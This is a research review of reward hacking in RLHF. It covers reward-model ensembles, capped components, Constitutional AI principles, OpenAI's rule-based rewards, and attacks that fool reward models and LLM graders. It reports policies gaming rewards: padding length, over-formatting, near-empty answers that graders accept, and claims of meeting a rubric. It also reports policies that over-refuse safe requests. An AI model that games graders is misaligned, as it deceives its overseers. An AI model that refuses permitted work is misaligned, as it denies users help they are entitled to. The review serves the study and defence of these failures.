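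Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results when they trained ensembles on human preferences instead of labels from a gold model. They suspected that reward models with the same pretrained base would make the same mistakes. To test this, they pretrained Google's T5 model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task.

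The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time, both on summaries of Reddit posts and on conversations with an assistant. Accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a weak predictor of which unusual answers a reward model will pick.

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can even vary from prompt to prompt, so the lowest of five models' scores may simply come from the model with the lowest zero point. To make the scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty on the squared sum of the scores for the two answers in each comparison, which pulls every model toward the same zero point.

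On the Reddit summaries, with the largest models, the best-of-n answer chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's answer 85.3 percent of the time. The rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained base and 90 percent for one with five separately pretrained bases. Under reinforcement learning, the reference reward sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most with single models and least with separately pretrained ensembles.

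How much reward hacking Eisenstein and colleagues detected depended on the model they used to judge quality. They first used a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When they switched to prompting Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data, more of the reinforcement learning runs showed declining quality. A gold model trained on the same preference data as the proxy can share the proxy's errors.

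Some reward hacks survived even in the most varied ensembles:

- *Assistant answers.* The share formatted as lists rose to about half, although only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data had that format.
- *Reddit summaries.* Their length doubled, and so did a measure of how much they copied from the post.
- *News summaries.* Training for factual consistency made them shorter and removed many of the numbers.

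The news summaries are especially relevant to rule-specific rewards because their reward came from a classifier for one property, whether the source article supports the summary, rather than from general preferences. A summary that leaves out the number of people injured cannot get the number wrong. The classifier can judge such a summary correctly and still reward it for being less informative, which is the missing-rule problem. Ensembles helped little on this task, and Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the same simple strategy could exploit every reward model.

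They explain the failures by noting that ensemble members usually give different scores to borderline answers but can all extend the same pattern to answers far from the training data. When a policy reaches such answers, all five models make the same error, and neither the mean nor the minimum of their scores will correct it. A compositional model has a similar weakness because all its features come from one scorer.

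Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share most of one network, add small trainable adapters to it, or average the weights of several reward models into one. Ensembles also remain a standard baseline. For example, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) compares its method with the mean of five fine-tuned reward models.

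### Capping each component

The components of a reward may each stop being useful at a different value. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the value above which increasing a component lowers quality. They looked for each component's proxy point and then trained a policy to stop there.

Moskovitz and colleagues ran a small experiment in which GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One component of the reward was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a line that a person wrote. The other came from a classifier that checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They averaged several other automatic measures of wording and variety as a stand-in for human ratings.

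They first trained policies to maximize each of the two components alone, with no KL penalty. Both times the evaluation score rose and then fell, so a narrow, clearly defined component can be overoptimized much like a general reward model. They then plotted the evaluation score against both components and fitted a surface to the results. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, and training toward that pair gave better results than training toward the separate points.

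Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the shift to correlation between the components. A line that matches the reference wording more closely will often match its intent too, so optimizing one component also changes the other. A developer who finds each component's limit separately may therefore set the wrong limits for the combination. Moskovitz and colleagues tested only one pair of components and did not vary the correlation, so their experiment cannot show how large the shift would be for other pairs. The features in a compositional preference model are also correlated, and the same problem could arise there.

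To keep each component at its limit, the most successful method changes what the policy maximizes:

minimize KL(π, π₀) subject to vᵢ = θᵢ for every component i

Here vᵢ is the policy's average score on component i and θᵢ is the proxy point. The policy stays as close to the original model as it can while reaching each target. During training, each component's weight increases when the component's score is below the target and decreases when it is above. The weight can become negative, which penalizes the policy for overshooting.

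This makes it harder for a high METEOR score to make up for a low intent score, because METEOR points beyond the limit add no reward and the weight on intent grows until the policy improves its intent score.

The method scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues gave each approach ten preliminary runs, to find the thresholds for the method and the best weights for ordinary reinforcement learning. The method was also more stable when they trained three times as long. The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10 percent too low sped up early progress but lowered the final score, and setting them 10 percent too high let the policy overoptimize. A variant that required each component only to reach its target did almost as well. Another variant maximized the weighted sum under upper limits and did worse, probably because its training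 was unstable.

Finding the thresholds requires access to the gold measure, which in practice could mean pausing training to ask people for ratings. Finding them would also be much harder with more components, since a surface over 23 rules needs far more data than one over two. Moskovitz and colleagues partly reduced the effort with a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, but they tried it only with the same two components. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same kind of constraint to one learned reward model, so capping does not depend on having separate components.

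### Specific principles and one general principle

A reward model that gives only one score can still be trained on labels produced using specific rules. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether making the rules specific helps. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a language model follows written principles to choose the better of two answers. A preference model then learns from those choices as it would from human ones.

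Kundu and colleagues trained one preference model to discourage five traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, risk-seeking, and insistence on a personal identity. They wrote four principles for each trait. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same questions and answer pairs, but labeled the pairs using nine wordings of one general principle, that the AI should do what is best for humanity. Any difference between these two models had to come from the principles. They also trained a third model using the general principle and a broader set of questions.

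In tests on nine sets of questions about the targeted traits, the model with specific principles did slightly better on average than the one with the general principle. Models using the general principle came close on several traits but were weak on personal identity, where they preferred the harmless answer only about 60 percent of the time. An AI's sense of identity has no obvious connection to the good of humanity. The general principle also worked well only with the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

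The order reversed on broader tests, where the models with the general principle were better than the trait model at recognizing which answers people considered harmless, and at judging helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together. This is consistent with DeepMind's finding that separate labels for each rule made a better classifier than one general label. DeepMind tested its classifiers on harms that its rules covered, while these tests included many harms outside the five traits.

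Kundu and colleagues then used the general preference model as a reward for reinforcement learning, and the policy overoptimized. Its answers were best at around 250 steps. After that it became evasive, often beginning with phrases like "I am not designed to", and crowdworkers found it less and less helpful. But an automatic harmfulness score kept improving, because evasive answers are rarely harmful. Adding human comparisons about helpfulness to the preference model's training data prevented the problem. The new policy was as helpful as one trained with Anthropic's earlier, more specific principles about harm, and nearly as harmless.

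They did not train a policy against the five-trait model, so the experiment cannot show whether specific or general principles are harder to game. Their main concern about the general principle is that it leaves the AI to decide what is good for humanity. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the same objection, noting that the model's training data may favor some perspectives in ways that are hard to detect before release. Specific principles give developers more control over the labels, but a policy may still not follow them. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows each principle in its constitution.

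## 2024: OpenAI's rule-based rewards and the over-refusal failure

DeepMind and Anthropic both used their rules to produce labels and then trained a model on those labels. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI instead applied their rules directly while training the policy. Their method, rule-based rewards, uses a language model to check each answer against short written statements and adds the result to an ordinary reward model's score. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI had used the method since it launched GPT-4.

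OpenAI's researchers wanted to avoid two problems with human preference data. First, annotators use their own judgment when instructions leave gaps. In one experiment, some annotators favored answers that gave users at risk of self-harm a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other regions. Second, some of the old labels became wrong whenever OpenAI changed its safety policy.

### From propositions to a reward

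The method begins with a policy for requests involving erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy assigns one of three responses to each kind of request. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for users who mention harming themselves, also acknowledges how the user feels. The model should comply with all other requests, including those that only sound dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful sentence.

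Mu and colleagues then wrote 21 propositions, yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, criticizes the user's morals, or includes disallowed content. They kept the propositions small because they had observed that language models judge one specific property more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy.

Rules combine the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. The same proposition can count for or against an answer. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, but that advice is a flaw in a hard refusal.

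The grader answers yes or no to each proposition, guided by instructions and examples. The reward uses the probability that the grader gives to "yes". The researchers calculate the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescaling so that the five classes sum to one. If the ideal class required only an apology (probability 0.9) and no judgmental language (probability 0.8), its value before rescaling would be 0.72. The product is close to zero when any requirement clearly fails.

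These probabilities are the features of the reward. There are 20 for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for requests that the model should answer. The total reward is a sum:

total reward = R + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R is the score from a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests. Each φ is a feature and each w is its weight.

### Fitting the weights

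To choose the weights, the researchers needed answers whose correct order they already knew, so they had a language model write four answers to each prompt. For a request that deserves a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a lecture, and an answer with the disallowed content. They then minimized a hinge loss, averaged over pairs of answers:

loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse answer − total reward of better answer)

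A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer leads by at least one point.

Suppose a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank and collects passwords. The table uses invented scores and only two features, with a weight of −2 for judgmental language and −4 for disallowed content.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
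| Brief refusal | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −1.84 | −1.34 |
| The phishing email | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | −3.94 | −2.44 |

The helpfulness score alone ranks the phishing email first and the brief refusal last, with an average loss of 1.87 over the three pairs. Adding the rule term reverses the order and makes every gap larger than one point, so the loss falls to zero and larger weights would not reduce it further.

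Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. People labeled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's prompts.

### A policy that refused everything

For comparison, Mu and colleagues also trained a policy in the usual way. Annotators who knew the safety policy well collected four answers to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers then trained a single-score reward model on these ratings and the helpfulness data. The first policy they trained against it had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation.

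The researchers traced the failure to the answers annotators had collected. For unsafe requests, the data contained many refusals with high ratings. To learn that refusing a safe request is bad, the reward model also needed refusals with low ratings. The instructions asked for diverse answers but did not specify how many safe requests should have a refusal among their answers, and only a third did. The reward model was therefore trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones.

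On a set of safe requests, this reward model scored refusals almost as high on average as helpful answers. Refusing was probably the easiest strategy to learn, because one stock refusal scores well on almost any request, while a helpful answer can go wrong in many ways and gets the lowest rating if the request is unsafe. The human safety data made up only about 1 percent of the reward model's training data, but it was enough to make the policy refuse too often.

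To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each safe request with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. They trained a new reward model on the result and used it for the human-data policy in all their reported comparisons. That policy no longer refused everything, but it still refused to answer a question about how to steal a base in baseball.

Anthropic had seen a similar failure a year earlier, when its policy trained on one general principle became evasive. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also includes overly cautious responses among its examples of reward hacking.

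### What a direct penalty fixes

With rule-based rewards, the grader checks every answer the policy writes in training. If the policy refuses a safe request, the grader detects the refusal and the reward drops, even if no annotator ever collected a similar refusal. The weights still depend on example answers, but the researchers generate these as needed and can include refusals of safe requests. Refusals are also easy to detect. The largest grader correctly judged whether an answer was a refusal 98.3 percent of the time.

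Mu and colleagues tested the correction directly by adding the rule term to the repaired human-data reward model, which still favored refusals. The share of safe requests that the policy answered rose from 75.3 to 91.7 percent, while the share of its answers free of unsafe content fell from 99.3 to 96.2 percent. (The appendix table with these figures appears to have two column headings swapped. The reading here is the one that fits the researchers' own description.)

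The penalty only works if the reward applies the right rules to each request. In the rule-based runs, an automatic classifier labeled each training prompt as one the policy should answer or refuse. People agreed with 85 percent of its "comply" labels and 90 percent of its "hard refusal" labels. On the remaining prompts, the reward could penalize the response that people wanted.

A policy can also stop refusing without becoming useful. The largest grader was only 82.9 percent accurate at classifying whether an answer complied fully, so grader error could sometimes let a thin answer pass as complete. If an answer is complete but poorly explained, no proposition covers the fault, and only the helpfulness model can penalize it.

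A high helpfulness score can also still outweigh a broken rule, because the total reward is a sum. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so the rule term has a fixed range, while the learned helpfulness score has no fixed ceiling. In the phishing example, the email would score higher than the brief refusal if its helpfulness score rose from 1.5 to just over 4.06. The hinge loss guarantees a safe margin only for answers like those used to fit the weights, and a heavily optimized policy may find answers with much higher helpfulness scores.

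Badly chosen rule scores can even create over-refusal. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a deliberately imbalanced reward for a model that takes images as well as text. On ambiguous requests, a refusal scores 2 points and an answer scores 0.5, so always refusing maximizes the reward. On risky requests, refusing scores 6 points more than answering, while on harmless ones answering scores only 3 points more than refusing. A policy that can't distinguish risky requests from harmless ones therefore scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one third. A revised reward lowered the score for refusing an ambiguous request to −0.2, which removed the incentive to refuse those requests.

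### Results against human data

In the main evaluation, members of the research team judged answers without knowing which model had written them. They labeled 283 of the test requests as ones a model should answer and 70 as ones that called for a hard refusal. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a model must do well on both to score high.

| Training | Not unsafe | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
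|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 ± 0.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 ± 1.3 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 ± 0.7 |

The lead over the human-data policy is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead over the helpfulness-only policy is only 1.3 points, little more than one standard error.

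That second gap was much larger on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified 85.7 percent of the helpfulness-only policy's answers as safe, compared with 95.2 percent for the rule-based policy and 98.8 percent for the human-data policy.

F1 penalizes a refused safe request and an unsafe answer equally. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse might still prefer the human-data policy, which gave no unsafe answers in the human evaluation. The results therefore show a better balance between the two errors but don't show greater safety.

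The comparison also does not isolate the effect of splitting the judgment into rules. The human-data policy learned from a preference model's single score, while a very large grader checked the rule-based policy's answers throughout training. The rule-based policy had also first trained on ideal answers written by a large model, while the human-data policy had trained on answers that annotators chose or wrote. When a policy skipped the training on ideal answers but kept the rule term, it answered 88.8 percent of safe requests instead of 93.7 percent.

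To compare the two methods with similar amounts of human work, Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 answers. The resulting policy answered 71.5 percent of safe requests and avoided unsafe content 94.9 percent of the time. The rule-based policy of the same size was about as safe, at 94.5 percent, and refused far fewer safe requests. Different people had labeled the two sets, so the researchers treat the comparison as a rough estimate.

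### Grader size and rule strength

Mu and colleagues used a grader comparable in size to GPT-4 in their main experiments and also tried three much smaller ones. For each grader, they measured how often it judged a proposition correctly and how often the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one.

| Grader | Compute, relative to the largest | Proposition accuracy | Ranking errors, safe requests | Ranking errors, hard refusals |
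|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 32.7% | 5.2% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The researchers measured accuracy on the same 518 answers they used to refine the grader's prompts, so the figures may be somewhat too high. Accuracy also varied widely between propositions, which the averages don't show. The medium grader was right only 29 percent of the time about whether an answer said it couldn't help, while the small grader was right 94 percent of the time.

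Ranking errors were much rarer than mistakes about single propositions. One likely reason is that the fitting can give little weight to features the grader judges badly. With small graders, the ranking errors were mostly on safe requests, and policies trained with those graders refused more safe requests. Over-refusal decreased as grader size increased, while safety stayed about the same.

The style of hard refusals was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. The researchers think the smallest graders mainly encouraged the policy to refuse, so it became good at refusing. Somewhat larger graders taught it to refuse less often but could not yet teach it to refuse well. An evaluation of refusal style alone would have made the smallest grader look good without showing whether the policy refused too often.

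OpenAI also tried replacing the fitted weights with hand-set ones, giving an ideal answer 1 point, a disallowed answer −1, and the other classes values in between. It ran one version with these weights and another with all of them multiplied by ten.

| Rule weights | Not unsafe | Safe requests not refused | Ideal hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
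| Set by hand, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

With the weights multiplied by ten, the policy was nearly as safe as the human-data policy of the same size and refused about half as many safe requests (12.3 percent compared with 24.7 percent). The researchers call this setting "overoptimized", but the larger weights only changed the balance between the rule term and the helpfulness score. They did not compare results from early and late in training, so the result does not show whether quality had peaked and begun to fall.

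### How robust the reward is under optimization

Mu and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards are not subject to the data problem behind their over-refusing policy. Their experiments support that narrow claim but provide little evidence about other kinds of gaming. The automatic evaluation used new prompts but the same propositions and a grader of the same size as in training. If the policy had learned to write unsafe answers that the grader missed, the evaluation would probably have missed them too. Mahmoud and colleagues later found that policies can learn to exploit a grader's errors in this way. The human evaluation guards against such misses, and it ranked the three policies in the same order as the automatic one.

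The lack of a long training run is a bigger limitation. The policy saw each safety prompt once in the main experiments, and the researchers averaged their results over five checkpoints near the end. They did not plot human ratings against KL divergence or continue training until quality fell. The results therefore don't show whether the rule term delays overoptimization or how it would fail.

Wang and Xiong (2025) ran a longer test in *AutoRule*, for general answer quality instead of safety. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explain why one answer in a pair was better, extract rules from its own explanations, and merge the duplicates. During training, an 8-billion-parameter model marked each rule as met or not. The reward was also a hybrid, adding a rescaled share of the rules met to a learned reward model's score.

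Wang and Xiong trained this policy and three others that used the learned reward model without the rules, each for two passes over the data. GPT-4o judged the answers on UltraFeedback, the dataset that also supplied the training prompts. After step 52, two of the policies without rules began to decline, while the one with rules held steady. The policy with rules also finished about 5 percentage points ahead of all three others on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of instructions.

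This is better evidence that rules can delay overoptimization, but several details weaken it:

- The third policy without rules also held steady on UltraFeedback. Its settings, chosen to control answer length, included a KL penalty five times as large and a lower learning rate, so it may have lasted simply by changing less.
- The grader credited a rule only if the answer was also concise. Versions without that demand won at most 75.7 percent of comparisons on UltraFeedback, no better than ordinary training at 75.9 percent. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from discouraging long answers.
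- Each checkpoint was scored on only 128 examples, which gives a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points on UltraFeedback. The trend over many checkpoints is more reliable than any single gap.

### Why keep a single-score model

Mu and colleagues limit their method to behavior that clear rules can describe and a grader can easily check. A rule against slang in an essay is easy to write, but rules that measure the essay's coherence are much harder to write. They therefore suggest using rules for specific requirements and human preferences for qualities that are hard to define. In their setup, the two parts also cover different requests, because the helpfulness model was trained without unsafe requests and could not distinguish a good refusal from disallowed content.

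This argument also explains why OpenAI fit the weights instead of making the rules as strong as possible. OpenAI says it aimed to enforce the safety preferences without changing the total reward more than necessary, so that the preference model could still guide things like writing style.

The experiments offer only weak support for using both the rules and the preference score. When the researchers removed the preference score on safety prompts and used only the rules, the share of safe requests answered fell from 93.7 to 91.3 percent, within the margin of error. But that measure only counts refusals. They expect the preference model to improve the quality of the answers, which they did not compare in this experiment.

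The preference model, which is kept alongside the rules, can still reward length or confident mistakes that no rule covers. Developers have to notice each new fault before they can write a rule against it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) automates both steps. During training, a separate language model periodically reads the policy's answers and their scores, looks for bad behavior that the reward model seems to reward, and writes a penalty for it.

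OpenAI later moved away from the sharp choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method the company used for GPT-5. The reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A refusal can still earn a good helpfulness score if it includes an explanation and useful alternatives, while a bare "I can't help with that" earns little.

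As with Sparrow's reranking score, greater helpfulness can still offset somewhat lower safety in borderline cases. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.6 receives 0.54, slightly more than the 0.50 given to a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that the new method was safer than refusal training on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and more helpful overall. They changed both the example answers and the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

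## 2025: inputs built to fool reward models and graders

The experiments on rule-based rewards judged policies after training, but in 2025 several research groups tested reward models and graders directly, using answers designed to expose their errors. Researchers use "robustness" for three different tests: rewording the candidate answers and checking that the right one still scores highest, searching for a bad answer that scores well, and training a policy against the reward to see whether its answers get worse.

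- *Rewording* shows how a reward model will cope with the ordinary variety of real answers, including typos and odd formatting. The changes do not target any particular model, so the test will usually miss a model's worst errors.
- *Searching* can prove that a serious error exists. It cannot show that ordinary training would reach that error, and a failed search does not prove that there are none. Sparrow's raters did something similar by hand, though they attacked the policy and not its reward.
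- *Training* comes closest to deployment, because it shows which errors a policy actually reaches. The result holds only for the algorithm, prompts and length of training that the researchers used.

### Rewording answers

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the prompts and answers of RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. RewardBench is a standard test in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher. They tested ten of the top-ranked reward models of December 2024. Seven gave each answer a score, and three were language models that picked the better of two answers.

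Wrapping the text in quotation marks lowered accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points for any model, while paraphrasing lowered it by 8 to 16 points for most of them. Some losses reflected what the models had learned from. In RewardBench, the correct solutions to math problems always put the result in a box, and the wrong ones put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from 95 to 73 percent. Misleading code comments, which called the correct program bad and the faulty one good, pushed eight of the ten models below 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Neither larger models nor models that compared answers in pairs were reliably more robust.

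To repair this, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores:

loss = (score(y) − s)² + α(score(y) − score(y′))²

Here s is the rating of answer y in the training data, y′ is a paraphrase of y, and α sets the size of the penalty for a difference between the scores of y and y′. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the alterations.

| RewardBench subset | Standard model | Trained with paraphrases |
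|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The drop roughly halved on both chat subsets, and the benefit extended to alterations the model had not seen in training. But the drop was smaller partly because the new model started from a lower point, and on safety the new model was worse in both columns.

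The researchers also used both reward models for best-of-64 sampling, which adds about 3.2 nats of KL divergence. The judge, Llama-3-70B, preferred the new model's picks in up to 59 percent of comparisons. It had also written the training paraphrases, so it was not a fully independent judge. Papers from other developers have since adopted the benchmark, including *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025).

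### Searching for bad answers that score highly

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, a method that automates the search for answers that fool a reward model. It uses reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter language model as an attacker. The attacker earns reward for answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. Such a large disagreement suggests that the target is wrong.

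The attacks targeted three leading single-score models. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer above one that a judge considered better. The last column comes from a policy that was simply trained against the target for three times the optimal duration.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 405B as judge | Overtrained policy, human judges |
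|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Each human figure is based on about 50 answers, with a standard error of 5 to 6 points where the rate was below 100 percent. The gap between the search and ordinary training is still large. The overtrained policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A reward model can therefore have severe errors that normal training rarely reaches, at least for runs of the lengths tested.

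The 24 percent figure from Llama 405B probably understates the damage to the 70B model, because Bukharin and colleagues note that the attacks may also fool language-model judges. An experiment that uses such a judge as its gold measure could miss the problem.

One target scored answers that repeated the prompt too highly, another penalized nonsense inside long answers too little, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on the 27B model transferred weakly to other models, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models.

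Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 successful attacks to a reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better. After two rounds of attack and retraining, their search for attacks no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a standard one. This is direct evidence that training on known failures delays overoptimization in a single-score model. In the gold-reward version of the experiment, the best reward reached during training was only slightly higher than with the standard model, so the main benefit was that quality did not fall after its peak.

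The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. The researchers retrained only 8-billion-parameter reward models, not the three large targets. The search relies on disagreement between two reward models, so it misses any error they share.

Disagreement also poorly predicted the quality of ordinary answers. Its correlation with the gold reward was −0.05 for answers from the original policy and −0.70 for the attacker's answers. Penalizing disagreement throughout training, as some of the 2023 ensembles did, may therefore add noise until the policy has moved far from its starting point.

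### Fooling language-model graders

When a training run collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a weakness in the language model grading the answers, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only a phrase that sounds like the start of a solution, and the grader kept marking it correct.

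The grader's task was as narrow as checking one rule in a rubric. Given a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, it output yes or no depending on whether the response matched the reference. Zhao and colleagues tested a range of graders with ten responses that had no content, using five sets of reasoning questions. The table shows how often the graders accepted these responses. The last column gives the graders' agreement with people on 500 ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

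| Grader | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to grade | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with empty answers added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

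Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did on ordinary answers, but it accepted empty answers more than four times as often. As with the reward models in the 2023 ensemble experiments, accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict behavior on unusual ones. Within the Qwen family, the larger 32B and 72B models accepted more empty answers than the 7B and 14B models.

The last row shows the fix proposed by Zhao and colleagues. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these fragments incorrect. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on these and 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The grader in the row above is the same base model fine-tuned on only the ordinary examples, and the comparison suggests that ordinary training in grading accounts for most of the improvement. The new examples mainly reduced the worst case. Because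 they resemble the attacks in the test, although the exact phrases differ, the result shows protection against only one class of weakness.

Two other remedies gave mixed results. Having the grader reason first and vote over five attempts lowered the average error rate for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9 percent but raised it for the 7B model to 40.4 percent. Hiding the question from the grader cut the larger model's error rate on grade-school math from 87.6 percent to zero, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning. One possible explanation is that a grader that sees a math question solves it and then credits the response with the grader's solution.

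*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a grader that marks answers to questions about images on separate criteria. The grader does not see the image because of a similar suspected fault. It judged 95.0 percent of criteria correctly on ordinary answers. On 250 answers built to exploit it, it gave undeserved credit 18.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent on irrelevant answers. Without a program to check exact values such as times and numbers, the rate on the exploiting answers rose from 18.0 to 21.2 percent.

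### What separate rules change

A specific question should reduce the influence of irrelevant features on the score. For example, a warm tone or an extra paragraph doesn't affect whether an answer gives a refund date.

Some of that benefit comes from saying what to check, even when the checks are not scored separately. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares ways of judging a mix of correct and flawed reports. When asked only for an overall verdict, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding. With six handwritten checks, it caught every flaw and still passed about 96 percent of the correct reports. It did equally well when the same six checks formed a single paragraph that it read as a whole. The reports were not written to fool the grader, so the experiment does not show whether the paragraph would work as well under optimization.

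Asking a grader a narrower question does not always remove the influence of length. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that a language model's overall scores were less closely related to essay length than human scores were. On another set of essays, scored trait by trait, the model's scores were somewhat more closely related to length than the human scores.

The larger problem is that one grader usually judges every rule. Suppose a rubric has ten rules of equal weight, and the grader has a 10% chance of wrongly crediting each rule that an answer fails. If the errors are independent, an answer that meets none of the rules gets full marks only if the grader makes ten separate mistakes. If the errors are fully shared, one such answer in ten triggers a weakness that makes the grader credit all ten rules.

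| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of full marks for one answer | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| Average score of the best of 16 answers | 0.29 | 0.81 |

The two graders look equally accurate on a random sample of answers but perform differently under optimization, which selects the rare answers that score too high. If all ten rules make their errors on the same answers, they protect no better than a single-score model that wrongly gives full marks to one bad answer in ten.

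Real graders fall somewhere in between. If the errors on any two rules have correlation ρ, then k rules average out noise only as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a related figure for language models that score several traits of an essay. After adjustment for real differences between essays, the trait scores had an average correlation of 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across graders. Human raters show this "halo" effect too, but how the two compare is unresolved. With ρ = 0.264, ten rules are worth about three independent ones. This is only an illustration, because the correlation comes from ordinary essays, and an attacker would look for answers on which the errors are more strongly correlated.

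Policies can find such answers in training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earn high rubric scores by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Such a claim can influence the verdict on every criterion at once. To measure the effect, the researchers regraded the answers and required the grader to find supporting text for each content criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues mention earlier work in which policies fooled rubric graders with long self-evaluations.

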